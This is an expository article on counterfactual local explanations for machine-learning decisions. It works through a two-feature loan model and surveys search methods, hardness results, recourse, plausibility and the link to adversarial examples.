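# Counterfactual Local Explanations and Explainability by Design

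## What a counterfactual local explanation is

Lenders, employers, parole boards and hospitals use machine-learning models to help decide what happens to people, and often nobody can follow how a model gets from a person's details to a decision. One response is a counterfactual local explanation, a changed version of one person's details for which the model would have produced a different decision, as in "with $10,000 more income, the bank would have approved the loan". It is counterfactual because the changed details are not the person's real ones, and local because it explains a single decision rather than the model's behaviour as a whole. In explainability by design, the people building a model make explainability a condition on it before anyone uses it, through its form, its training objective or a test it has to pass.

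### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank looks at two facts about each applicant, income and debt, both in units of $10,000. Machine-learning researchers call such inputs features. The bank computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 4

and approves the loan if the score is 0 or more. A rule that sorts inputs into classes like this is a classifier. In a real bank nobody would pick the 2, the 3 and the 4 by hand; a training algorithm would choose them to fit the outcomes of past loans, after which they stay fixed.

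An applicant who earns $40,000 and owes $20,000 has income 4 and debt 2. Her score is 8 − 6 − 4 = −2, and the bank refuses her. If her income had been 5 with the same debt, her score would have been 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 and the bank would have approved her. So income 5 with debt 2 is a counterfactual for her. The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary, which for this model is the line 2 × income − 3 × debt = 4. All her counterfactuals lie on that line or beyond it.

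The formula would be a global explanation because it covers every applicant, while the counterfactual covers only her. Another applicant with income 5 and debt 3 scores −3, so an income of 5 is not enough for him. Amgoud and Cooper (2026) formalize this distinction in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. A counterfactual is weakly valid if putting its new values into the original case changes the decision. It is strongly valid if every possible case containing those values gets a different decision. They prove that no method can guarantee, for every classifier and every input, a strongly valid counterfactual made up entirely of new values. They classify nearly all existing methods as producing one type of local counterfactual.

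A counterfactual is a post hoc explanation because a bank can compute it after training, without changing the model. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that this requires only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, so it works even for opaque models such as neural networks and random forests. Linear formulas, decision trees and rule sets are readable because of their form, and choosing one of them is the most familiar kind of explanation by design. A designer can also combine the two approaches by requiring, during training, that the finished model leave refused applicants a counterfactual that they can realistically achieve.

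### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give counterfactuals to the people their automated decisions affect. At the time, there was a debate over whether European data protection law grants a right to an explanation. Some of the obstacles they considered were commercial, since companies do not want to publish their models and people who know a model's rule may game it. In their example, an applicant who was refused a loan is told that he earned £30,000 and would have got the loan at £45,000. He learns which external facts the decision depended on, but not how the model works internally. They doubted that anyone could explain those internal workings to a lay person, since even the small neural network in their first experiment, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each,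 had 941 weights.

Counterfactual explanations were meant to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and work out what to change before applying again. Much of the later disagreement about counterfactuals comes from treating these three different aims as one.

Wachter and colleagues based their justification for counterfactual explanations on the theory of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapted this idea to say that if a change in some fact would have changed a person's belief, that fact helps to explain why she holds it. Replacing the belief with the classifier's output and the fact with the applicant's income gives the loan sentence. They also used the "closest possible world", familiar from David Lewis's work on counterfactuals, so that the ideal explanation changes the applicant's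 details as little as possible.

The proposers acknowledged that this form of explanation was older than their proposal. Rule-based expert systems could justify a recommended tax cut by citing high inflation and a trade deficit, and that justification is easy to rewrite as "if inflation had been lower, the system would not have recommended a tax cut". In 2013, Martens and Provost had explained document classifiers' decisions by finding words whose removal would stop a website from being classified as "adult".

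James Woodward's account of causal explanation fits the loan case more closely than the theory of knowledge does. In *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, Hitchcock and Woodward (2003) say that an explanation consists of the actual values of some variables, a relationship Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ), and the outcome that follows from the two. The relationship explains the outcome only if it also holds for some other values that would have produced a different outcome. In one of their examples, a plant's height is a weighted sum of water and fertiliser plus an error term. The bank's score has the same form without the error term. Such a relationship lets us answer what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", and the requirement excludes irrelevant factors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a man who takes birth control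 pills and does not get pregnant. He would not have got pregnant without the pills either, so they don't explain the outcome.

By this standard, a single counterfactual explains rather little. Woodward's explainer provides the whole function g, whereas the bank provides only one further value of it. The applicant therefore learns that an income of 5 would have been enough, but not what a smaller debt would have done.

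The psychological case for thin explanations comes from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of over 250 social science publications on explanation. Its first finding is that people ask why P happened rather than Q, not just why P happened, though they often leave Q unspoken. Someone who wonders why a program labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" is content to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. For a refused applicant, the unspoken Q is approval. People also rarely expect the complete cause of an event; they select one or two causes and call those the explanation.

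*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) relays the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben's objection that traditional theories of explanation can already handle contrasts, so the contrastive turn was unnecessary. The paper also makes a practical point that holds even if Ruben is right: an explanation of one case is simpler to generate than an account of the whole model. Verma and colleagues hold that a counterfactual does not explicitly answer a "why" question, and that "your credit score was too low" would be the answer to why. If Miller is right, the difference between the two kinds of answer is small, because the question already contained the comparison with approval.

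### Choosing among many counterfactuals

One refusal has infinitely many counterfactuals. Here are four for the applicant with income 4 and debt 2. The figures are rounded, and distance is measured in a straight line, in units of $10,000.

| Change | Income | Debt | Score | Distance | Features changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More income | 5.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Less debt | 4.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
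| Some of each | 4.31 | 1.54 | 0 | 0.55 | 2 |
| Much more income | 6.00 | 2.00 | 2 | 2.00 | 1 |

Researchers judge counterfactuals by several properties. Validity means that the model gives the desired outcome for the counterfactual. For this applicant, income 5 with debt 2 is valid, while income 4.5 with debt 2 scores −1 and is not. Cost measures how much the counterfactual changes the original input, usually as a distance. On the table's measure, paying off debt has a cost of 0.67 and raising income has a cost of 1. This treats a dollar of debt repaid as equal to a dollar of extra salary, though the applicant may not see them as equal. Sparsity means that few features change, so a counterfactual that alters only income gives her one thing to work on.

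Plausibility is how closely a counterfactual resembles real cases with the desired outcome. The formula does not require it. For example, an applicant with income 1 and a debt of minus 0.67 would score 0, though the bank has never had a customer with negative debt. Wachter and colleagues noticed this problem with images, where the nearest picture that changes a classifier's label tends to lie slightly outside the space of real pictures. They concluded that whether a counterfactual comes from a possible world matters at least as much as how close it is to the original case.

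A counterfactual is actionable if it involves only changes the person can make. If the applicant's debt is a fixed-term loan that she cannot repay early, she cannot use any counterfactual with a lower debt as a plan.

The benchmark *CEL* (2026) and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) both use the terms "plausibility" and "cost" but measure them differently. *CEL* scores plausibility by the likelihood of the counterfactual under a statistical model of the data. *Fair Recourse for All* uses a neural network's error in reconstructing the counterfactual, on the principle that outliers are harder to reconstruct. Plausibility scores from the two therefore cannot be compared. The two works also use different distances to measure cost.

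These properties conflict even in a model with two features. The closest of the four counterfactuals changes both income and debt, so choosing it means giving up sparsity. If nearly everyone the bank has approved earns at least $60,000, only the counterfactual with income 6 resembles a real approved customer, and it is twice as far from the applicant as the one with income 5. Verma and colleagues illustrate the same conflict with a refused case that can cross the boundary by two paths. The shorter path ends among combinations of features unlike any in the training data, so staying close to the data requires the longer one.

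Which property should take priority depends on what the explanation is for. A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race is not actionable at all, but it is exactly what she would need to contest the decision. Verma and colleagues treat such a counterfactual as evidence that the model is biased.

Wachter and colleagues suggested giving people several diverse counterfactuals, so that the bank doesn't have to guess what each applicant can change. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that choosing a single explanation gives the chooser a good deal of power over the person receiving it, but that giving out many eventually reveals the model. In the loan example, two counterfactuals are enough. An applicant who knows that the rule is linear can find the bank's decision boundary by drawing a line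 through income 5 with debt 2 and income 4 with debt 1.33.

### True of the model and still bad advice

The sentence "with income 5 and debt 2 the bank would have approved" describes the bank's model, and the formula alone determines whether it is true. It can still fail as advice, because in practice a person cannot change one input and hold the others fixed. Suppose the applicant moves to another city for a job that pays $10,000 more and borrows $5,000 to cover the move. Her income is now 5, her debt is 2.5, and her score is 10 − 7.5 − 4 = −1.5. The bank refuses her again, even though the explanation she received was correct.

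Barocas and colleagues illustrate this with a model that uses income and length of employment. A better-paid job elsewhere raises the applicant's income but resets his length of employment, so he can reach the stated income and still be refused. If he waits for a raise instead, both features improve, and a raise smaller than the stated one may be enough. In the loan model, too, the refused applicant can reach a score of 0 with much less than the extra $10,000. If she earns $4,000 more and also pays off $4,000 of debt, her score is 8.8 − 4.8 − 4 = 0. All of this assumes that the bank still uses the same model when she reapplies.

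Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against using counterfactual explanations as recommended actions, because the explanations describe the profile a person needs but not how to reach it. Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Recourse*, separate the question of what profile would have got the applicant the loan from the question of what actions would have led to that profile. Being able to query the model is enough to answer the first question, but the second also requires knowing how the features affect one another, such as how moving for a job affects debt.

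Wachter and colleagues left out causal models because they are hard to build accurately and harder to explain to a lay audience, and because at least one use of counterfactuals doesn't need them. If the bank's file records the applicant's income as 4 when she earns 5, the counterfactual shows her that the mistake led to the loan being refused, and nobody has to know how income and debt interact. Omitting causal models seems right for checking records and contesting decisions, but it does not work for recourse, meaning a change a person can feasibly make, without too much burden, to reverse an unfavourable decision. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, show that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations linking the features. They therefore look for actions that succeed with high probability, since those equations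 are generally unknown.

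## How an algorithm finds the nearest counterfactual

A person can find a counterfactual for the two-feature loan model by hand, but a model with fifty features and thousands of weights requires a search algorithm. Some algorithms return a counterfactual that is probably close to the applicant, while others return the closest one and a proof that nothing closer exists.

Wachter and colleagues borrowed their search from the way engineers train models. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for the x′ that minimises

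λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real input, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input x′, y′ is the score she needs, and d is the distance between the two inputs. The number λ sets how much missing that score matters relative to distance. The formula uses the score rather than the decision to approve or refuse because most small changes leave the decision the same, so the search would have no slope to follow.

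### A gradient search on the loan model

The refused applicant, with income 4 and debt 2, scores −2 and needs 0. In this example, λ = 1 and d is the squared straight-line distance, which keeps the arithmetic short. At her real values, the objective is (−2)² + 0 = 4.

The search first computes how fast the objective changes with each feature. The slope is −8 for income and +12 for debt, so raising income or reducing debt lowers the objective, and debt has the stronger effect. The search then multiplies each slope by a small number, say 0.02, and subtracts the result from the feature. Income rises by 0.16 to 4.16, debt falls by 0.24 to 1.76, and the score becomes −0.96. A second step gives income 4.23, debt 1.65 and a score of −0.50. After about ten steps, income settles at 4.29 and debt at 1.57, with a score of −0.14.

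The bank would still refuse her. At λ = 1, improving the score further would increase the distance more than it would reduce the squared error, so the algorithm raises λ and searches again.

| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.174 | 1.739 | −0.870 |
| 1 | 4.286 | 1.571 | −0.143 |
| 10 | 4.305 | 1.542 | −0.015 |
| 100 | 4.307 | 1.539 | −0.0015 |

The values approach income 4.31 and debt 1.54, the point on the decision boundary nearest to her in a straight line, but never reach it. For this model the score is exactly −2/(1 + 13λ), which is below 0 for every λ, so each row of the table is still a refusal. Wachter and colleagues stop when the solution is close enough. In their diabetes experiment they asked what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and the explanations they print give a score of 0.51. A bank that wants valid counterfactuals has to aim slightly past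 the boundary and then check the result with the model.

For a linear model, a formula gives the nearest point, so no search is needed. The method is useful for neural networks, which have no such formula. Their objective can have local minima, points where every small step gives a worse result even though a better solution exists elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can be used as a set of diverse counterfactuals. They found that the choice of optimiser mattered little and used ADAM, a standard one for training neural networks.

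Parmentier and Vidal (2021) object in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* that the results of searches with random starts depend on where they begin, so the same person can get different explanations on different runs.

### Why the distance decides how many features change

Suppose the bank measures distance as the sum of the absolute changes instead of in a straight line. The applicant is 2 points short. Lowering debt by one unit adds 3 points and raising income by one unit adds 2, so the nearest counterfactual lowers debt by 0.67 and leaves income alone. The mixed change that was nearest in a straight line has a distance of 0.31 + 0.46 = 0.77 on this measure. If her debt is fixed, her income has to rise by 1.

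Minimizing squared distance instead spreads the change over both features, because the first small change in any feature adds almost nothing to the total and each further one adds more. The best split is proportional to the model's weights, which is why the changes of 0.31 and 0.46 are in the ratio 2 to 3. In a linear model with fifty features, a search that minimizes straight-line distance will usually change all fifty, while one that minimizes the sum of absolute changes needs to change only one, provided that feature can move far enough. A lender could also count the features that change, but then raising income and lowering debt each give a distance of 1, so this measure doesn't rank one above the other.

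Wachter and colleagues recommend the sum of absolute changes, with each feature divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median of the distances between each person's income and the median income. Dividing by the MAD makes a change count for less when the feature varies a lot between people. This can reverse the advice. If the MAD is 2 for income and 0.5 for debt, raising income by 1 counts as 0.5 and lowering debt by 0.67 counts as 1.33, so the advice is now to raise income. The formula also fails on some ordinary data. If more than half of the bank's customers have no debt, the MAD of debt is 0, and a change in debt can't be divided by it.

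Their law school experiment shows how much the choice of distance affects the counterfactual. They trained a small network to predict first-year grades from undergraduate grade average, entrance exam score and race, then looked for the nearest counterfactual that would give each student an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With plain squared distance, his counterfactual had a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, but this distance treats a change of five grade points the same as a change of five exam points. Dividing by the standard deviation gave 3.5 and 33.1. With the MAD-weighted sum, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and only the exam score changed, to 32.4. The MAD-weighted sum left the grade average unchanged for all five students they list.

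The dataset codes race as 0 or 1, but the gradient search treated it as a continuous quantity and at one point produced a race of −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search twice, once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and keeping the closer result. This works for one binary feature, but twenty would require more than a million runs.

### Exact search for linear models

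Integer programming handles such features directly. An integer program is a minimisation problem in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, and commercial and free software for solving them has existed for decades. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, use one to find the cheapest change for linear models. Their program takes in the model's weights, the applicant's features, and a list of the changes she could make to each feature, with a price for every change. A variable that is 0 or 1 records whether the plan includes a given change. The plan may include at most one change per feature, and together the changes have to make up the shortfall in the score. For the loan applicant, that last condition reads

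2 × (rise in income) + 3 × (fall in debt) ≥ 2

The solver finds the nearest counterfactual without trying every combination of values. It fixes some of the variables and temporarily lets the others take fractional values, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance to every counterfactual with those fixed values. If the bound is greater than the distance to a counterfactual already found, the solver discards the whole group. Once no groups remain, the closest counterfactual found is the nearest one possible.

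The same procedure can show that no plan exists. If the applicant's debt is fixed and her income can rise by at most 0.5, her score cannot get above −1, and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. Ustun and colleagues treat this as a certificate that the model gives her no recourse. A gradient search that finds no plan cannot prove that none exists, because it may have missed one. In their experiments, the solver took less than 0.1 seconds to find an optimal plan or prove that none exists.

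The algorithm is guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual only among the listed changes. If the bank lists income and debt in steps of $5,000, the nearest counterfactual for the applicant is at a distance of 1, about 50% more than the true minimum of 0.67. With steps of $1,000, the distance is 0.7. Ustun and colleagues show that small enough steps remove the problem.

Because the penalties for changing each feature come from a list, they can follow any rule. Ustun and colleagues propose two rules based on percentiles, which do not depend on the units of each feature. The first sets a plan's penalty to its largest percentile shift in any feature. If the lowest penalty among plans that work is 0.25, every plan that works moves some feature by at least 25 percentiles. The second uses the logarithm of the share of people above a given value, so the same percentile shift has a larger penalty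 near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income halves that share and has a penalty of 0.69, while moving from the 50th to the 55th has a penalty of 0.11.

To give an applicant several options, the algorithm solves the optimization problem repeatedly. After each solution, it adds a condition that rules out the combination of features that solution changed. The loan applicant would get one option that lowers debt, one that raises income and one that does both. "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" calls the resulting list a flipset and suggests that lenders include it in the notices that American law requires them to send to people they refuse.

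### Exact search for tree ensembles

Gradient search fails on tree ensembles, which are models that combine the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is above 4.5, and gives the same output for all inputs with the same test results. Its output therefore changes only in sudden jumps, and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with three small trees and approves an applicant who gets at least two votes. The first tree votes for her if her income is above 4.5, the second if her debt is 1.5 or less, and the third if her income is above 5.5. With income 4 and debt 2, she gets no votes. Distance is the sum of the absolute changes to her features. Raising income to just over 5.5 wins two votes at a distance of about 1.5, while raising it to just over 4.5 and cutting debt to 1.5 wins two votes at a distance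 of about 1.0. The nearest counterfactual therefore changes both features. This distance measure tends to favor changing few features, but it doesn't guarantee that once the boundary is no longer a straight line.

The feature tweaking method of Tolomei and colleagues (2017), an older heuristic, would have missed this. It looks for the smallest change that flips one tree's vote, then checks whether the whole ensemble's decision changes too. For this applicant, the changes that flip the first or second tree's vote flip only that one, which isn't enough to change the decision. The change that flips the third tree's vote also flips the first's, so the method would return that plan, at a distance of 1.5.

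Exact methods rely on how the thresholds in the trees cut each feature into intervals, because the model treats all values in the same interval identically. The three trees divide all possible applicants into only six boxes. Larger ensembles have far too many boxes to check one by one. Ten features with fifty thresholds each produce more than 10¹⁷ boxes.

Parmentier and Vidal express the problem as a mixed-integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers and others need not be. Their method, OCEAN, represents the counterfactual's path through each tree as one unit of flow that enters at the top and leaves through a single leaf. At each depth of each tree, a 0-or-1 variable sets whether the flow goes left or right. Further conditions keep the trees consistent, so that the flow cannot follow a branch for income above 5.5 in one tree and a branch for income below 4.5 in another.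 A final condition requires the desired outcome to win the vote. OCEAN is fast in large part because it uses far fewer 0-or-1 variables than earlier programs.

The tests used eight datasets, with forests of 100 trees and 20 cases to explain in each dataset. OCEAN found the optimal counterfactual in an average of 0.5 to 3 seconds. Feature tweaking found valid counterfactuals for six of the datasets and none for the other two. On those six, it took longer than OCEAN and returned distances between 1.4 and 31.7 times the minimum. An applicant who gets an answer at 31.7 times the minimum has no way to tell that smaller changes would be enough, because making all the listed changes would still get her approved.

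A second family of exact methods uses logic solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. MACE, which Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera proposed in 2020, translates the model, the distance and any restrictions into logical formulas. It then runs the solver repeatedly to check whether an approved input exists within distance r, narrowing r down to a chosen precision. The approach extends to small neural networks built from ReLU units, because each unit adds one choice, between outputting zero and outputting the weighted sum of its inputs. Forty units already allow about a trillion combinations of these choices. In Parmentier and Vidal's comparison, MACE exceeded the 900-second limit on four of the eight datasets.

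*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent comparison of exact solvers, on ten datasets and three kinds of ensemble. It also introduces CPCF, a constraint-programming method that stores the index of the interval each feature falls in and rules out intervals as soon as they conflict with a choice already made. On random forests whose trees contribute confidence scores, CPCF's median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across datasets, compared with 5.8 to 61.9 seconds for OCEAN. These times include setting up the problem, which earlier studies usually left out. Both methods proved optimality for more than 99% of the queries.

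Where each tree casts one vote, Raevskaya and Lehtonen's (2025) method, based on maximum satisfiability, was usually the fastest. Their solver must satisfy some conditions, such as the desired outcome winning the vote, and incurs a penalty for breaking others, such as income staying the same. Counting votes is easy to express in logic, but adding up fractional scores requires very large formulas, and the method lost its advantage on forests that use them. MACE came first in one of 3,380 comparisons. Vidal is an author of both OCEAN and CPCF, so an independent test of those two would be welcome, but the conclusion that exact search is practical for forests of this size holds whichever is faster.

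OCEAN and CPCF also produce useful answers before they finish, because they keep track of the nearest counterfactual found so far and a lower bound on the minimum distance. If that counterfactual is at a distance of 1.05 and the lower bound is 1.00, the bank knows that its answer is at most 5% farther away than the nearest one.

### Search through queries alone

All of these exact methods need access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor who can only query the model cannot use them. The auditor's simplest option is to sample random inputs near the applicant's and keep the nearest one that the model approves.

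Genetic search improves on this by building new candidates from the best earlier ones. It starts with random candidates, submits them to the model, and ranks them by whether the model approves them and how close they are to the applicant. Then it combines features from the best candidates, makes small random changes, and repeats. For the loan applicant, the first round might include two approved candidates. One has income 5.5 and debt 2, at a distance of 1.5 from the applicant, and the other has income 4 and debt 1, at a distance of 1. A random change to the second raises its debt to 1.2, which the model still approves and which reduces the distance to 0.8. After many rounds, the smallest distance should come close to 0.67.

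Every candidate that the search returns is certain to be valid, because the search has already checked the model's decision on it. It may not be the closest counterfactual, however, and a failed search does not show that the applicant has no recourse. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes evolutionary methods of this kind as the most popular choice for data with categories, such as occupation or type of housing.

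DiCE, a method for producing several counterfactuals together, comes from Mothilal, Sharma and Tan's *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2020). It minimises the average prediction error of the set plus a multiple of its average distance from the applicant, minus a multiple of a diversity score. The diversity score is the determinant of a table K, whose entry for counterfactuals cᵢ and cⱼ is

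Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The diversity score of two counterfactuals at distance D from each other is the determinant, 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 when they are identical. For example, if one counterfactual has income 5 and debt 2 and the other has income 4 and debt 1.33, the sum of the absolute differences is 1.67 and the score is 0.86. Pairing the second with income 4.1 and debt 1.4, which is nearly the same advice, lowers the score to 0.27.

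The average distance between counterfactuals would also reward variety, but it can be large even when two counterfactuals in a set of three are identical, if the third is far from them. The determinant is 0 in that case, because two rows of the table are the same.

The published method searches by gradient descent, and its software also offers random and genetic search for models without gradients. The diversity term favors counterfactuals that differ from each other, so some of them will usually be further from the applicant than necessary. Ustun and colleagues' flipsets avoid this because each option is the smallest change that works for its combination of features, but flipsets only work for linear models.

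### Which models make the problem hard

Artelt and colleagues collected proven results on how hard it is to find the nearest counterfactual, and added their own. A problem is tractable if some algorithm always solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if such an algorithm for it would also give one for each of thousands of other problems, including scheduling and routing problems, for which nobody has found one. Most researchers believe that no such algorithms exist, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

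| Model | Finding the nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|
| Linear model | Tractable |
| Monotonic model (raising a feature never lowers the score) | Tractable |
| Single decision tree | Tractable |
| Binary decision diagram (a tree whose branches can rejoin) | Tractable |
| k-nearest neighbours (a vote among the most similar past cases) | Tractable for continuous features and straight-line distance; NP-hard for absolute changes or yes-or-no features |
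| Neural network with ReLU units | NP-hard |
| Ensemble of trees, linear models or networks | NP-hard |

In a single decision tree, an algorithm can find the nearest counterfactual by visiting each leaf that leads to approval, computing the smallest change to the input that reaches it, and keeping the smallest of these changes. A tree of depth 5 has at most 32 leaves. A forest of 100 such trees has up to 32¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves, most of which no single input can reach, and no known method quickly finds the reachable ones in every case.

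The entry for linear models depends on how cost and plausibility are defined. The problem is easy when cost is the number of yes-or-no features that change, because an algorithm can change the most influential features first. When each feature has its own cost and can only change as a whole, finding the lowest-cost combination is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard. Ustun and colleagues accordingly call their own problem hard, but they solve it in a fraction of a second. Requiring plausibility can also make the problem hard for linear models if the test for plausibility is complicated enough.

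When an exact answer takes too long to compute, computer scientists usually look for an approximation, such as an algorithm whose result is never more than twice the minimum. Artelt and colleagues study approximations to Wachter's objective, the sum of squared error and distance from the original input, for models that output a number. They prove that if the features are yes-or-no and P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any useful factor of the minimum, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This holds for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

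The proof starts from a puzzle known to be NP-hard, which involves choosing true or false for each of many variables to satisfy a list of conditions such as "A is false, or B is true, or C is false". Artelt and colleagues build a network that outputs 0 if its input satisfies every condition and an enormous number if it breaks any. Then they ask for a counterfactual with output 0. The penalty for missing this target is so large that even a very poor approximation would have to hit it, and would therefore solve the puzzle.

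This construction is hard because it is hard to find any input with the desired output. A bank usually has approved customers on file, and each of their records is a valid counterfactual, however distant. The theorem therefore matters less for ordinary lending than the exponential factor suggests, although the difficulty can return when an applicant cannot change her age or past defaults and no record on file fits her. Weng and colleagues (2018) had earlier shown, as Artelt and colleagues also report, that for ReLU networks with n neurons, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer much better than ln n times the minimum distance, again assuming P ≠ NP. That factor is about 7 for 1,000 neurons.

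Nearly all of these results assume yes-or-no features. For continuous features such as income, Artelt and colleagues say the question is largely unexplored, so nobody knows how far from optimal most gradient search results are. There are no hardness results for counterfactuals that account for how features affect one another.

### Promising every applicant the cheapest change

A bank that uses a linear scorecard or a single decision tree can give every refused applicant either the smallest change that would get them approved, among the changes it has listed, or a proof that none of those changes would work. With a tree ensemble, it can do this for nearly every applicant. The problem is NP-hard, which describes how the worst cases grow, but the forests tested so far are evidently not among them. Parmentier and Vidal solved even their largest ones, with 500 trees, in under two minutes. For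 the few applicants whose search runs out of time, the bank can state the best change found and how far it could be from the minimum. For a large neural network, the bank can check with the model that a change works, but it has no general way to guarantee that the change is the smallest.

Artelt and colleagues conclude that the field might reasonably settle for a counterfactual with acceptable properties instead of the best one, though they allow that some applications may need exact answers, which would rule out some models. Parmentier and Vidal argue that optimality should gradually become a requirement. The evidence for tree ensembles favours Parmentier and Vidal, since an exact answer takes seconds to compute and a heuristic one can call for many times more change than necessary. Khouna and colleagues add that heuristics can be unfair because their errors can fall unevenly, so that one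 applicant is told to do little more than the minimum while another is told to do far more than she needs to.

A guarantee that a counterfactual is the nearest one holds only for a particular measure of distance. For the loan applicant, the nearest counterfactual changed both income and debt under one measure, only debt under another, and only income under a third, and a solver can prove that each is optimal under its own measure. The bank has to choose the measure and should say which one it chose.

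The smallest change that would reverse a decision can also be very large. Ustun and colleagues trained two credit models, one on a full dataset and the other on the same data without anyone under 35. They set both models to approve 10% of people and computed the smallest change that would get each refused person approved. The median young adult had to shift at least one feature by 14 percentiles under the first model and by 66 under the second.

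## Making counterfactuals realistic and achievable

Even when a solver proves that no counterfactual is closer than the one it found, that counterfactual can describe a person who could not exist, like the law student with a grade average of −1.6. With images, the problem is instead that the nearest picture a neural network labels differently often looks exactly like the original, because the change is too faint to see. Security researchers call this an adversarial example, an input that resembles a real case but that the model gets wrong.

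### One search with two uses

*Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out that researchers had been running the counterfactual search since 2014 to fool networks. Whether the aim is to explain or to fool, the search looks for the smallest change to an input that gives a different output. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the algorithms. One attack, DeepFool, multiplies the model's weights by the missing score and divides by the sum of the squared weights. For the refused loan applicant, with income 4 and debt 2, this gives 0.31 more income and 0.46 less debt, the changes that the gradient search approached. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that for a linear score, with the right settings, the search of Wachter and colleagues can return the same point as DeepFool and as a second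 well-known attack.

The change is easy to see in a loan application because only two numbers can vary, but an image has many more. Suppose a linear classifier reads 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and each weight is 0.02 or −0.02. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 points, and nobody would notice the shift.

*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) reviews the dispute over whether this arithmetic explains adversarial examples in real networks. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed these examples to linearity, while Tanay and Griffin argued that linearity is neither necessary nor sufficient. Ilyas and colleagues found that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people do not use. If they are right, an invisible change can accurately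 show what the network responds to, even though it is useless to the person asking.

Wachter and colleagues knew that counterfactuals and adversarial examples come from the same search, and they offered two ways to tell them apart. They said that adversarial examples use distances that spread the change over many inputs, and that they lie outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both distinctions. Su and colleagues had shown that changing one pixel is enough to make a network mislabel most images, so adversarial changes can be concentrated too. Adversarial images also still work after someone prints them and photographs them with a cheap camera, so they can exist in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that the difference lies in what the features mean, since people can understand a change in income but not a change to a single pixel.

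Freiesleben replies that an attack can also change meaningful features. In his example, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. He proposes distinguishing adversarial examples from counterfactuals by misclassification, which only adversarial examples require. A model that classified handwritten digits perfectly would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it is a 9, but no adversarial examples. A smaller difference is that an attacker needs an input close enough to the original, while an explanation needs the closest one. A slightly more distant input may include a change of gender that made no difference to the decision.

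Misclassification is the better test for images, where anyone can see that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. It is harder to apply to loans, because nobody can tell from an income of 4.31 and a debt of 1.54 whether a borrower would repay, and a lender only observes repayment by the people it approved. Most work on realistic counterfactuals therefore checks plausibility instead, which is easier to measure.

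### Paths through real cases

The simplest way to keep a counterfactual realistic is to choose it from the people already in the data. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) do this in *FACE* and also require a chain of similar cases leading from the applicant to the counterfactual. They object to telling a low-skilled mortgage applicant to double his salary without mentioning the skills he would first have to gain.

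FACE treats each past case as a point and links two points if they are close enough. Each link's weight is its length multiplied by the negative logarithm of the density of cases at its midpoint, so links that cross empty regions have high weights. A standard shortest-path algorithm then finds the path with the lowest total weight to a case for which the model predicts the desired outcome with enough confidence.

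Suppose the bank links customers who are no more than 0.6 apart. Carl, with income 4 and debt 1.3, got a loan, but he is 0.7 from the applicant, so they are not linked. The bank refused Ana, with income 4.5 and debt 1.8, and approved Ben, with income 5 and debt 1.6. Ana is 0.54 from both the applicant and Ben, so a path runs through her to Ben. If the density is 0.5 along the way, each link has weight 0.54 × 0.69 = 0.37 and the path has a total weight of 0.75. A direct link to Carl through a region with density 0.05 would have weight 0.7 × 3.0 = 2.1, even if the bank allowed it. FACE therefore recommends Ben's profile, although Carl's is closer.

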